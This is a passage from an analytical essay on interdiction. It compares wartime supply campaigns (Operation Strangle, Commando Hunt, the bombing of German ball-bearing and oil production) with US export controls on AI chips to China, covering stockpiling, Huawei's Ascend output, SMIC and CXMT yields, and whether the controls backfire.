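The difficulty is finding out who the customer is. The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and a Chinese company can rent through a shell company in Singapore or a reseller in Dubai. BIS expects data centres and exporters to check for "direct or indirect ownership or control", according to the rule quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Much of the investigation therefore falls to companies that earn money from the customers they are checking.

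The exemption for recommendation systems may be even harder to enforce. ByteDance can plausibly say it needs tens of thousands of chips to choose videos for TikTok's users, and many of the same chips can train a language model. To tell which use it is, the operator would have to look at what its customer is running, which most cloud companies say they do not do.

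## Repair and stockpiles

Smugglers and tenants find ways around a closed route. The other side can also repair the route, which here means either restoring a damaged or closed link or living off stocks stored before the closure until the link works again. The result of interdiction then depends on how fast one side closes routes and how fast the other repairs them, so the length of each closure matters as well as the number of closures.

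### Cutting and mending

Suppose bombers cut a railway once in every 1/a days of operation, on average, and crews take r days to mend it. A full cycle lasts 1/a + r days, and trains run for 1/a of them. The share of the time that the line is open is therefore

(1/a) / (1/a + r) = 1/(1 + a·r)

A line that works for ten days between cuts and takes two days to mend is open 83% of the time.

An army that needs only part of the railway's capacity can withstand much more disruption. If it needs a share q, supplies fall short only when a·r is greater than (1 − q)/q. An army that needs a fifth of capacity runs short only if repairs take more than four times as long as the line works between cuts. For an army that needs a twentieth, repairs have to take more than 19 times as long.

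Attackers therefore look for targets that are slow to repair. If crews can fill a crater in four hours, an attacker who wants to keep a rail line below a fifth of its capacity has to hit it again within an hour of each repair. If crews need four days to rebuild a bridge, the attacker has a day to strike again. Attacking many points on one line also helps. If ten bridges are each open 83% of the time, independently of one another, all ten are open at once only 16% of the time. But crews can reduce this effect by unloading a train at a broken bridge and reloading the goods on the other side.

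Stocks delay a shortage. If an army has S tons in store, receives i tons a day and uses a larger amount, c tons a day, its stock runs out after S/(c − i) days. Suppose it has 10,000 tons and receives 800 a day. On a quiet front it uses 700 a day, so its stock grows. If an enemy offensive forces it to use 1,800 a day, the stock runs out in ten days, even though the bombers are stopping no more traffic than before.

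### Operation Strangle in Italy, 1944

In early 1944, German armies were holding the Allies south of Rome. On 19 March, Allied air commanders ordered Operation Strangle to reduce German supplies until the Germans could no longer maintain their forces in central Italy. Ira Eaker, who commanded the Allied air forces in the Mediterranean, had predicted that such attacks would drive the Germans back well past Rome. In just under eight weeks, aircraft made about 50,000 individual flights against railways, roads and ports and dropped 26,000 tons of bombs, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official US history edited by Craven and Cate.

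Some planners had wanted to concentrate on marshalling yards, where railways sort their trains, while others argued for bridges. In practice, it took an average of 428 tons of bombs to block a yard and 196 to destroy a bridge, and bridges were harder to repair. But the planners knew that the German forces needed only about 5% of normal Italian rail traffic, so the bombers had to keep the lines closed nearly all the time.

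In Italy during the Second World War, Allied air attacks kept the railway between Florence and Rome blocked for most of a 57-day period. Mark (1994), in *Aerial Interdiction*, reports from Italian records that the line from Florence south to Chiusi was blocked on 50 of those days, and the line from Chiusi to Rome on all 57. The Germans brought railway engineers from France and reopened some lines for a few hours or a night at a time. They moved supplies the rest of the way by truck, but Allied fighter-bombers made the roads so dangerous that the trucks had to travel at night.

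Doubling the length of a round trip halves what a fleet of trucks can deliver. The table shows the effect on the German Fourteenth Army, which faced the Allied beachhead at Anzio. The first row shows what its trucks could have done if they had been able to drive by day.

| | Truck capacity (tons) | Round trip | Possible deliveries per day (tons) | Needed per day (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April, day and night | 2,226 | 2 days | 1,113 | 980 |
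| 15 April, nights only | 2,226 | 4 days | about 555 | 980 |
| 8 May, nights only | 2,330 | 6 days | 388 | 940 |

Even so, the Germans did not retreat. In *Operation STRANGLE (Italy, Spring 1944)*, a study for RAND, Sallagar (1972) concluded that the campaign had less effect on supplies than its planners expected. It helped the Allies mainly by paralysing the German armies' movements once the ground offensive began. The two German armies' combined stock of ammunition grew during Strangle, from 32,743 to 37,456 metric tons. That was enough for 30 days at the rate they used it in the battle that followed.

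Mark objects that this rate is what a defeated army managed to fire, which may be much less than it needed. Heavy fighting had also emptied the depots before Strangle began, so one would expect the stocks to grow somewhat. The Germans wanted about three standard issues of ammunition in store before a major battle, but their Tenth Army never had more than one and a half. Some of that stock was of little use, such as captured shells that fitted only a few Italian guns.

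This is good evidence that the Germans would have been better supplied without Strangle, but not that the campaign achieved its stated aim. It failed partly because the Allies thought the two armies needed 4,500 tons of supplies a day, when they could get by on about 2,850.

The ground offensive began on 11 May, and Rome fell on 4 June. By then, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, German reserves of fuel and ammunition had fallen below the danger point. The usual explanation is that fighting raised consumption, as in the example with 10,000 tons. Mark considers this overrated, because the Allies attacked on a narrow front and the Germans could concentrate their trucks behind the few divisions that were fighting. In the quiet weeks before the offensive, supplies had been tight because there were too few trucks for the longer journeys. Both explanations can be true, because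 higher consumption hurts an army when its transport has no spare capacity, and bombing can use up that capacity beforehand.

### The second Strangle, in Korea

The US Air Force used the name again in late May 1951, against Chinese and North Korean forces. It aimed to help the US Eighth Army advance to the 38th parallel and to stop the Chinese from building up supplies for another offensive. This time aircraft mainly attacked roads, blowing craters in them and scattering small bombs around the holes to delay the repair crews.

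The North Koreans had assigned almost 20,000 men in twelve engineer regiments to the roads, with crews often only three kilometres apart. They usually filled a crater within hours, and they cleared the small bombs by shooting at them or dragging a rope across the road. By early July, American intelligence estimated that Chinese and North Korean forces were adding 800 tons a day to their stocks. A Chinese division needed only about 40 tons a day, while an American division, which was nearly twice as large, needed 500.

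In August the Air Force turned to the railways. By the second month its aircraft were destroying track faster than crews could replace it, and in November officers predicted that the attacks alone would force a retreat. Then more anti-aircraft guns and Chinese fighters forced the bombers higher or drove them away, and the share of bombs that cut a track fell from nearly 13% to 7%. Confirmed cuts fell from 4,100 in November to 2,400 in December. Repair crews also got faster, mending the track bed in two to six hours and even the largest bridges in two to four days. On 28 December the Fifth Air Force, which ran the campaign, conceded that the other side had broken its blockade.

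Pilots had overstated the campaign's success. Photographs confirmed fewer than a third of their claimed rail cuts. Crews on night missions claimed 6,761 trucks in October alone. But when a sceptical general had expert crews bomb abandoned trucks in daylight, they destroyed only 1.8 trucks for every 100 bombs.

Korea also supports the argument about consumption. Intercepted messages showed that during the Chinese offensives of April and May 1951, Chinese troops were short of food because their transport was busy carrying ammunition. Mark thinks such shortages were an important reason the offensives failed. Once the front stabilized, the Chinese could build up supplies. They fired 8,000 artillery and mortar rounds in July 1951 and 102,000 in May 1952, after months of attacks on their railways.

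### Commando Hunt on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

From November 1968 to March 1972, in campaigns called Commando Hunt, US aircraft attacked the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads through Laos by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south. Their main targets were trucks, because there were too many roads to close. By late 1971 American intelligence knew of 2,710 miles of road, and the North Vietnamese built at least 310 more in the next few months. Repair crews often filled the night's craters by dawn. In early 1972 the Americans mined one of the exits into South Vietnam, but kept it closed for only 7 of 58 days.

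The last campaign, in the dry season of 1971–72, had the most advanced equipment, including sensors along the roads and gunships that could find trucks in the dark. Fighter-bombers flew 4,209 sorties against trucks, but aircraft had to fly another 4,066 against anti-aircraft defences. The Air Force claimed 4,727 trucks destroyed and 5,882 damaged. It calculated that only 16% of the 30,947 tons of supplies entering southern Laos reached South Vietnam or Cambodia.

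That percentage depended on several assumptions. Analysts multiplied the number of trucks that sensors detected by three or four tons, then subtracted three tons for each southbound truck destroyed on the move, one ton for each one damaged, and half a ton for each explosion at a depot. The CIA called this a "numbers game". At the end of March 1972, North Vietnam launched its biggest offensive of the war so far, with several hundred tanks that had come through Laos almost entirely undetected.

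Stockpiles help explain how North Vietnam could do this. According to American estimates, about 20,000 tons of supplies were left in Laos from the previous dry season before the campaign began. North Vietnam also had about 9,850 trucks in storage, twice as many as the Air Force claimed to have destroyed, and was importing more. It could usually choose when to fight, and an army that can wait until its depots are full is very hard to starve, even if most of what it sends never arrives. Mark adds that the Air Force had used the same kind of statistics to declare the previous year's campaign a success. If both claims had been right, the offensive could hardly have happened.

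### Stocking up before a rule

Export controls close a supply route by law rather than by physical attack, and buyers often know in advance when the controls will take effect. A company that stocks up before then can keep working as if the route had been repaired.

Buying early can save money even when a new rule is uncertain. If a part costs $100 now and a buyer sees a 60% chance that a new rule will double its price, the expected later price is $160. If storing the part and tying up the money costs $30, buying now is cheaper, at $130 in total. Russia's purchases of integrated circuits in December 2021 fit this pattern.

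The largest known case of stockpiling in AI involves HBM, the stacked memory in AI chips. On 2 December 2024, BIS announced controls on all HBM more advanced than HBM2E, with full compliance required by 31 December. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the roughly four weeks between those dates. They put China's total at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. At that ratio, the 7 million stacks would supply about 860,000 chips. That is about a year's supply, since Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to produce 805,000 Ascends of all kinds in 2025.

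The real warning was longer, because officials and the press had signalled the rule for months. Samsung also had memory to sell, since it had failed to win a place in the supply chain for Western AI chips. A buyer can't stock up nearly as fast when the manufacturer has a waiting list, as Nvidia often does.

Huawei built up its stock of processors by deception. The United States had barred it from using TSMC since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, ordered nearly 3 million Ascend dies (the unpackaged pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) from TSMC as if they were its own product, then passed them to Huawei. Researchers discovered this in October 2024, according to a 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. TSMC has since faced a possible $1 billion penalty, which would not recover the dies.

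Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's stock of TSMC dies was more than 2.9 million. Each 910C contains two dies, so this was enough for about 1.45 million chips. Huawei had enough stored high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 1.6 million, and it needed both parts to make the chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year and of TSMC dies by about June 2026. After that, its output would depend on new Chinese production and whatever it could smuggle.

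The obvious remedy is to give less notice, as BIS did in November 2026, when its rule on overseas data centres took effect three days after release. But short notice makes it harder for honest companies to comply, and it does not help when another country sells the same goods. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch firms from its controls on chipmaking tools and leaves their governments to impose their own controls. According to Patel and colleagues, those controls often come six months later or not at all, and Chinese firms use the gap to order years' worth of equipment.

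### Keeping the machines running

Buying a chipmaking machine before a ban is worth more to a Chinese manufacturer than buying parts such as memory stacks, because a machine can make chips for years, while a memory stack goes into only one chip. China spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. China's share of ASML's sales of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Not all of this was stockpiling, because China was also building many factories for older kinds of chips.

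Machines break down, however, and the repair formula applies to them too. If a machine runs for 30 days between faults and the manufacturer's engineers repair it in one day, it is available 97% of the time. Without those engineers, it might run for only 15 days between faults and take ten days to repair, so it would be available 60% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but this is why a ban on servicing would probably reduce a factory's output without stopping it.

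Such a ban gives the interdictor an advantage the bombers in Korea lacked. The crews who repaired North Korea's railways lived beside the tracks and worked for the other side, but many of the engineers and parts that keep advanced chipmaking machines running come from the machines' manufacturers in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

Chinese factories have found some ways to manage without them. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a *Financial Times* report from December 2025 that the factories were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers, well enough to keep making advanced phone and AI chips. A factory with several machines can also strip one for parts to repair the others. North Korean crews did this with double-track railways, taking rails from one track to repair the other, which worked until they ran out of spare track.

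The committee wants Congress to make it illegal to service any tool under US export controls in China's advanced chip factories. This would be hard to enforce. American officials need China's permission to inspect a machine there, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security staff escort them on the visit.

### How fast a stock of chips loses value

A stockpiled chip can do the same work for years, but unlike stored shells, which keep most of their value, it loses value relative to the newer chips competitors can buy. If speed keeps doubling every 1.43 years, the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, today's best chip on the market will have 62% of the speed of the best one after a year, 38% after two years and 23% after three.

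Growing demand for computing also makes a stockpile of chips run short sooner, as an offensive does with ammunition. If a company has just enough H100s today and its needs double every year, those chips will meet half its needs after one year and a quarter after two, even if none breaks. The shortage will affect the training of new models first. Older chips remain useful for running existing models, because those models still fit in their memory.

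New AI chips quickly outperform older ones, which limits how far ahead a company can sensibly stockpile. North Vietnam could leave supplies in Laos from one dry season to the next and lose little by waiting. A company that keeps AI chips in a warehouse for three years loses three years of computing, and would then need about four of them to match one new chip.

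## Substitution, from wartime bottlenecks to Chinese AI chips

A stockpile delays a shortage, but when it runs out the user has to find another way to meet the need. Substitution means doing so with a different good, producer or method. Russia mostly found new routes for foreign goods. China is also trying to make its own AI chips, so the long-run effect of the US controls depends heavily on how good those chips become and how many China can make.

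### Essential goods and essential uses

In both world wars, planners looked for goods that the enemy's economy could not do without. The American economist Mancur Olson argued in the early 1960s that no good is essential in itself. Most goods have many uses, some vital and some trivial, and a VoxEU column quotes Olson as saying that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". When supply falls, people give up the trivial uses first, so their loss is only the expense of serving those uses in the next-best way.

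Suppose a country uses 100 units of ball bearings a month, and the cost of doing without one depends on where it goes:

| Use | Units | Cost of going without, per unit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain bearing works almost as well | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| A plain bearing works after a redesign | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| A plain bearing works but wears out fast | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Nothing else works | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

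The damage from losing half the supply is 40 × 1 + 10 × 3 = 70, or 5% of the 1,330 from losing all of it. Losing 90% does 330 of damage, or 25%, so the last tenth of the supply accounts for the other 75%. If every tank needed a fixed number of ball bearings, losing half the bearings would instead mean losing half the tanks. Olson criticised planners for choosing targets with models that assume such fixed ratios.

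British food supplies in the Second World War fit the argument. Before the war, Britain imported nearly two thirds of the calories its people ate. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first nine months of the war, yet calories per person stayed roughly constant. Farmers grew more, and people ate less of the foods that took up the most shipping. Olson thought this worked because Britain was rich enough to have many inessential uses to give up, and because enough ships still got through to cover the essential ones.

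### Ball bearings and oil

In 1943 about half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. American bombers attacked it on 17 August, and in September its output was 35% of the earlier level. Yet the US *Strategic Bombing Surveys*, which draws on captured records and interviews with German officials, found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

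If the other plants kept working normally, Germany still had about 68% of its usual supply. In the example above, a loss of 32 units affects only uses where a plain bearing works almost as well. The Germans redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearings and drew on large stocks. They also spread production over more sites, which was possible because the bombs had damaged buildings much more than the machine tools inside.

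They had time to do so because the Americans stopped bombing Schweinfurt for four months after losing 36 of 200 aircraft in the August raid and 62 of 228 in a second raid in October. The case is good evidence that an industrial economy can cope with a partial and interrupted loss, but much weaker evidence that it can cope with a complete and lasting one.

The campaign against German oil came closer to that. Germany had almost no oil of its own and made most of its fuel from coal. Allied bombers began to attack the synthetic fuel plants in May 1944.

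| Monthly output of the synthetic plants (tons) | Before the attacks | Summer 1944 | September 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 316,000 | 107,000 (June) | 17,000 |
| Aviation petrol | 175,000 | 30,000 (July) | 5,000 |

The plants were themselves a substitute for imported oil, and Germany had no other replacement. Romania and Hungary had supplied about a quarter of its liquid fuel in 1943, but Soviet troops occupied the Romanian fields in August 1944. As many as 350,000 men worked on repairing and dispersing the plants, but the plants were huge and complex, and the bombers kept returning. They attacked the largest plant, Leuna, 22 times, and its output averaged 9% of capacity until the end of the war.

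Fuel stocks lasted about six months. The Luftwaffe cut pilot training, and early in 1945, 1,200 German tanks massed on the Vistula could not move for lack of fuel. How much of this was due to bombing the plants is disputed. *Economic Warfare* (Harrison, 2023) notes that the British survey of the bombing gave more weight to attacks on the railways, which stopped existing fuel from reaching its users.

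The same plants made much of Germany's nitrogen, used in both fertiliser and explosives. At first the government protected explosives production by taking nitrogen from farms, whose share it planned to cut from 54% to 25% and then to nothing. Once it had used up that reserve, factories began to fill shells partly with rock salt. Germany gave up the less important uses first, consistent with Olson's argument, but the loss was so large that the vital uses suffered too.

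### Soviet copies of IBM computers

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet Union. The country had built its own working electronic computers by the early 1950s, as Goodman notes in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*. But in 1966 its planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, according to the online essay *The Rise and Fall of the Soviet Computer Industry*. The Soviet bloc eventually built more than 15,000 of the resulting machines, known as Ryad or ES computers.

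The Soviet Union hoped to save time and money by building copies of IBM's computers, which could run programs already written for IBM machines, as the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* explained in the 1970s. By the time of that report, the Ryad programme was at least three years behind schedule, and large-scale production was still several years away. IBM had meanwhile moved on to the System/370, which the Soviet bloc also copied, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR*. A copier can hardly start until the leader has a product on sale, so even perfect copying leaves a lag about as long as the copying takes.

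In March 1985 the CIA (1985) still measured the American lead in microprocessors, mainframes and supercomputers in years. The embargo probably wasn't the only reason. The CIA blamed a late start in computer-aided design, which the shortage of good computers made worse, and mentioned officials who feared that people could use computers against the state. The Soviet case shows that substitution can supply a country with thousands of usable machines and still leave it behind for decades, but we can't tell from it how far behind the Soviet Union would have been with free access to Western computers.

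### Huawei's chips in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The table below breaks down the estimate by chip and source of memory. The last column converts the chips to H100 equivalents at Epoch AI's rate, about half an H100 for each 950 and three quarters for each 910C.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
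|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million much faster chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. About two fifths of the computing power Huawei produces comes from chips that use foreign memory.

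Huawei's chips still matter to China. If China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies, Huawei will add more than 40% to that in one year. That addition is also larger than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

The newest Ascend chips can do about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers. The gap is smaller per dollar. If the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 costs $40,000, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

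The two versions of the 950 illustrate Olson's point about uses. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. It then generates the answer piece by piece, fetching its weights again for each piece, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts and gave it less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, which generates the answers. It kept the scarce HBM for the 950DT.

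Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips through a very fast network, compared with 72 chips in one of Nvidia's racks. Huawei plans a system of 8,192 chips for late 2026. In that system, distant chips share connections that can become congested, so performance depends on software that keeps most traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published the figures that would show how well this works. The largest Ascend site described in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is in Inner Mongolia and has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

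### SMIC and the missing lithography machines

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip manufacturer, makes the processors for the 950. It has no EUV machines, so it relies on repeated exposure with older deep-ultraviolet ones. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for TSMC's process for Nvidia's next chips.

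Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, below 50% on a process for which TSMC gets 90%. Large chips suffer most, because each one has more room for a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is

yield = e^(−D·A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. With the same density of defects, a die of 665 square millimetres, the size Huawei used in the 910C, would have a yield of 18%. The 950 uses dies of about 400 square millimetres, which would have a yield of 35%. A wafer holds more of the smaller dies too, so Huawei would get about 3.3 times as many good ones from it. The price of this substitution is that each die has less room for circuits.

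China is also trying to replace foreign chipmaking machines with its own. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, copies foreign equipment and has raised $2.8 billion, according to Patel and colleagues. But Epoch AI expects that China's own advanced lithography machines will probably not be ready until after 2030. Until then, SMIC would be limited to roughly the transistor density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which entered mass production in 2020.

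Huawei mainly plans to get around this by stacking one layer of circuits on top of another, which it calls LogicFolding. It reports that a phone chip it folded this way in 2026 has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41% less power. An AI chip is much harder to fold because it is several times larger and gives off far more heat, and Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack denser circuits in 2028.

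Most of the equipment for bonding two layers together is outside US export controls, so China had a reason to choose this method. The Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter.

### Memory is the tightest input

SMIC can already make more processor dies than Huawei can use. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Ascend dies, it could make tens of millions a year. Huawei's 1.5 million chips need about 3 million dies. But Huawei is short of HBM, now that it has nearly used up its stock of foreign memory.

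ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's biggest memory maker, is the main hope for replacing it. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that the company has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites an October Reuters report that only 20–30% of CXMT's chips work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At 25%, CXMT needs 2.8 wafers to get as much usable memory as SK Hynix gets from one. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3.

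Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November. CXMT planned to begin limited production by the end of December. This timing casts some doubt on Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM in 2026. Patel and colleagues had forecast enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI uses data from the same research firm. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's output would fall from 3.8% of Nvidia's to about 3.3%.

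The shortage is already affecting buyers. Four Chinese chip designers, including Huawei, raised their prices by 20–50% in September. In early December Huawei asked prospective customers for a later chip, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own HBM, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*. Huawei's researchers are due to present their own HBM design in February 2027. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design has twice the density of data connections found in the chips Samsung and SK hynix mass-produce. But a design alone does not improve yields, which are CXMT's main problem.

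### Software

Programmers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, software that Nvidia has been improving since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger. Developers complain that CANN has bugs, crashes often and is poorly documented. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete the run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

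Many Chinese developers therefore run finished models on Huawei's chips and save their Nvidia chips for training, where a crash can waste the work of thousands of chips. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware.

Huawei has made a choice similar to that of the Soviet planners who copied IBM. It built support for CUDA's way of organising calculations into the 950, which makes it easier to move programs over from Nvidia but takes up scarce space on the chip. Huawei has also published much of CANN's code so that others can fix it. Software is probably the gap that China can close fastest, because no export control stops Chinese programmers from improving it.

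### More optimistic estimates

Some analysts think China is closer. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* places Chinese HBM one generation behind, with CXMT moving to the next type, HBM4, in 2027. That gap may be about right for the design, but Futurum also describes CXMT as already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E, which is hard to reconcile with CXMT's low yields.

Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. That is about twice Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone. Even if the other companies together matched Huawei's computing power in 2026, the Chinese total would be less than 8% of Nvidia's.

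The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumed very high production of 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. It still estimated that Huawei's computing power would fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve faster.

The most optimistic estimate comes from Patel and colleagues, who calculated that with enough HBM for all its processors, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, or a sixth of Nvidia's output. If this is right, the HBM shortage has cut Huawei's output to less than a quarter of what it could have been.

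### When the bottleneck could move

Epoch AI models what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, which leaves out the 950PR as well as chips with foreign memory. Nvidia's lead is then the product of two ratios, how much more usable HBM it has and how much more computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
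| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

By 2028 Huawei's disadvantages in memory and processors would be about equally large. CXMT would have more than three times as much wafer capacity for HBM as at the end of 2026, with better yields, but Nvidia's chips would have far more computing power per gigabyte of memory. Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents that year, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Compared with today, it would benefit less from more memory and more from better processors.

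Huawei could respond by putting less memory on each chip, but then it would need more processors, and SMIC's capacity could become the limit. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China makes would raise Huawei's 2028 output to about 11% of Nvidia's, but it would cost over $40 billion.

Epoch AI modelled a scenario for 2030 that is very favourable to China, in which the country's wafer capacity for HBM grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. These forecasts cover supply and do not account for algorithms that need less computing power. They also depend on how much equipment CXMT can still buy abroad, which is as much a political decision as a technical one.

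### Do the controls backfire?

Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that selling chips to China protects the American lead. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this view, but that does not make it wrong. The argument that controls backfire has four premises:

1. Controls create demand for Chinese chips.
2. That demand makes the chips better.
3. The improvement would not have come otherwise.
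4. What China gains is worth more than the chips it loses.

Much evidence supports the first premise. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls. In its latest annual report it described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from competing for China's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei's AI chip sales could reach $12 billion in 2026, at least 60% more than in 2025, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. But Washington is only partly responsible. Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, while the licences for the H200 allow Chinese buyers to use the chip only inside China, so a company that obeys both rules cannot use it.

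Demand improves chips by paying for research and by exposing faults. Finding faults matters most for software. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to move their programs to CANN, and every problem they solve helps the next customer. Demand does much less to improve memory and lithography while Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. Higher prices help pay for factories and research, but a state that subsidises the industry heavily could pay for these anyway. Soviet computer makers had captive customers for decades and did not catch up, although they lacked the competition that Huawei faces from Cambricon and others.

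The third premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe China without the controls. China's government named AI hardware as a weakness in its 2017 development plan, and Huawei had its first Ascend AI chip by 2019, three years before the October 2022 rules. CANN is about as old. But Chinese developers still buy Nvidia's chips when they can get them, so without the controls Huawei would probably have had far fewer demanding customers. The United States had also been restricting Huawei since 2019, which gave China an early reason to worry about its dependence.

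The January 2026 decision to allow some H200 sales partly tests whether American controls were the main source of demand for Huawei's chips. If they were, relaxing them should have sent many customers back to Nvidia, but Beijing held those customers back. This suggests that China would now pursue its own chips whatever Washington does, though it does not show that China would have tried as hard if the controls had never existed. *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2025) describes the same difficulty across three centuries of economic warfare. So much else changes during a conflict that it is hard to tell what would have happened without the economic measures.

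The fourth premise has a break-even point. Crediting the controls with all 880,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei will make in 2026 is surely too generous to the backfire argument. Even then, because Nvidia will make 23 million, the controls increase China's supply only if China would otherwise have bought less than 3.8% of Nvidia's output (880,000 / 23,000,000). If smuggling, renting and licensed sales replace half of the chips that China would have bought, the break-even point rises to 7.7%.

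China would probably have bought more than that. Even with the controls, about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there, counting Chinese chips. Ten per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 2.3 million H100-equivalents. So in 2026 the controls almost certainly leave China with less computing power than it would have without them.

The answer could change by 2030. If Huawei's output reached the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's favourable case, it would be more than a tenth of Nvidia's likely output in 2028. The backfire argument would then hold for 2030 if the controls were the main cause of Huawei's growth and Nvidia's output had stopped growing after 2028. China would still have lost chips to the controls in earlier years.

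The argument also applies much better to some controls than to others. Selling China finished Nvidia chips takes customers away from Huawei, but selling it HBM or lithography machines removes the limits on what Huawei can make. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators asked Washington in 2025 to relax the controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. They probably wouldn't have asked for this if they thought the HBM controls were helping China. Someone who accepts all four premises for finished chips can therefore still support the controls on memory and chipmaking machines.

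## Delay: measuring interdiction in months

Huawei's substitutes take years to develop, so US controls can delay China even where they cannot stop it. Denial succeeds only if the adversary never gets the capability. Delay is measured by the time added to the whole project, which can be much less than the time an embargo adds to one delivery.

### The critical path

Project planners divide a project into tasks and record which ones have to finish before others can start. Tasks that do not depend on one another can run in parallel. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent tasks, and its length is the shortest time the project can take. A task off the critical path has slack, the time it can slip without delaying the project.

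Suppose a developer needs 12 months to acquire chips and 15 months to prepare its data and engineering. It can do both at once, and then needs 6 months to train the model:

max(12, 15) + 6 = 21 months

The chips have three months of slack. An embargo now adds 12 months to acquiring them, so they would arrive in month 24 and the developer would finish in month 30. But a domestic supplier can deliver equally good chips in 20 months, and the developer, who knows about the embargo from the start, goes there instead:

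max(20, 15) + 6 = 26 months

A 12-month obstruction has bought five months. Slack absorbed three of the other seven, and substitution absorbed four.

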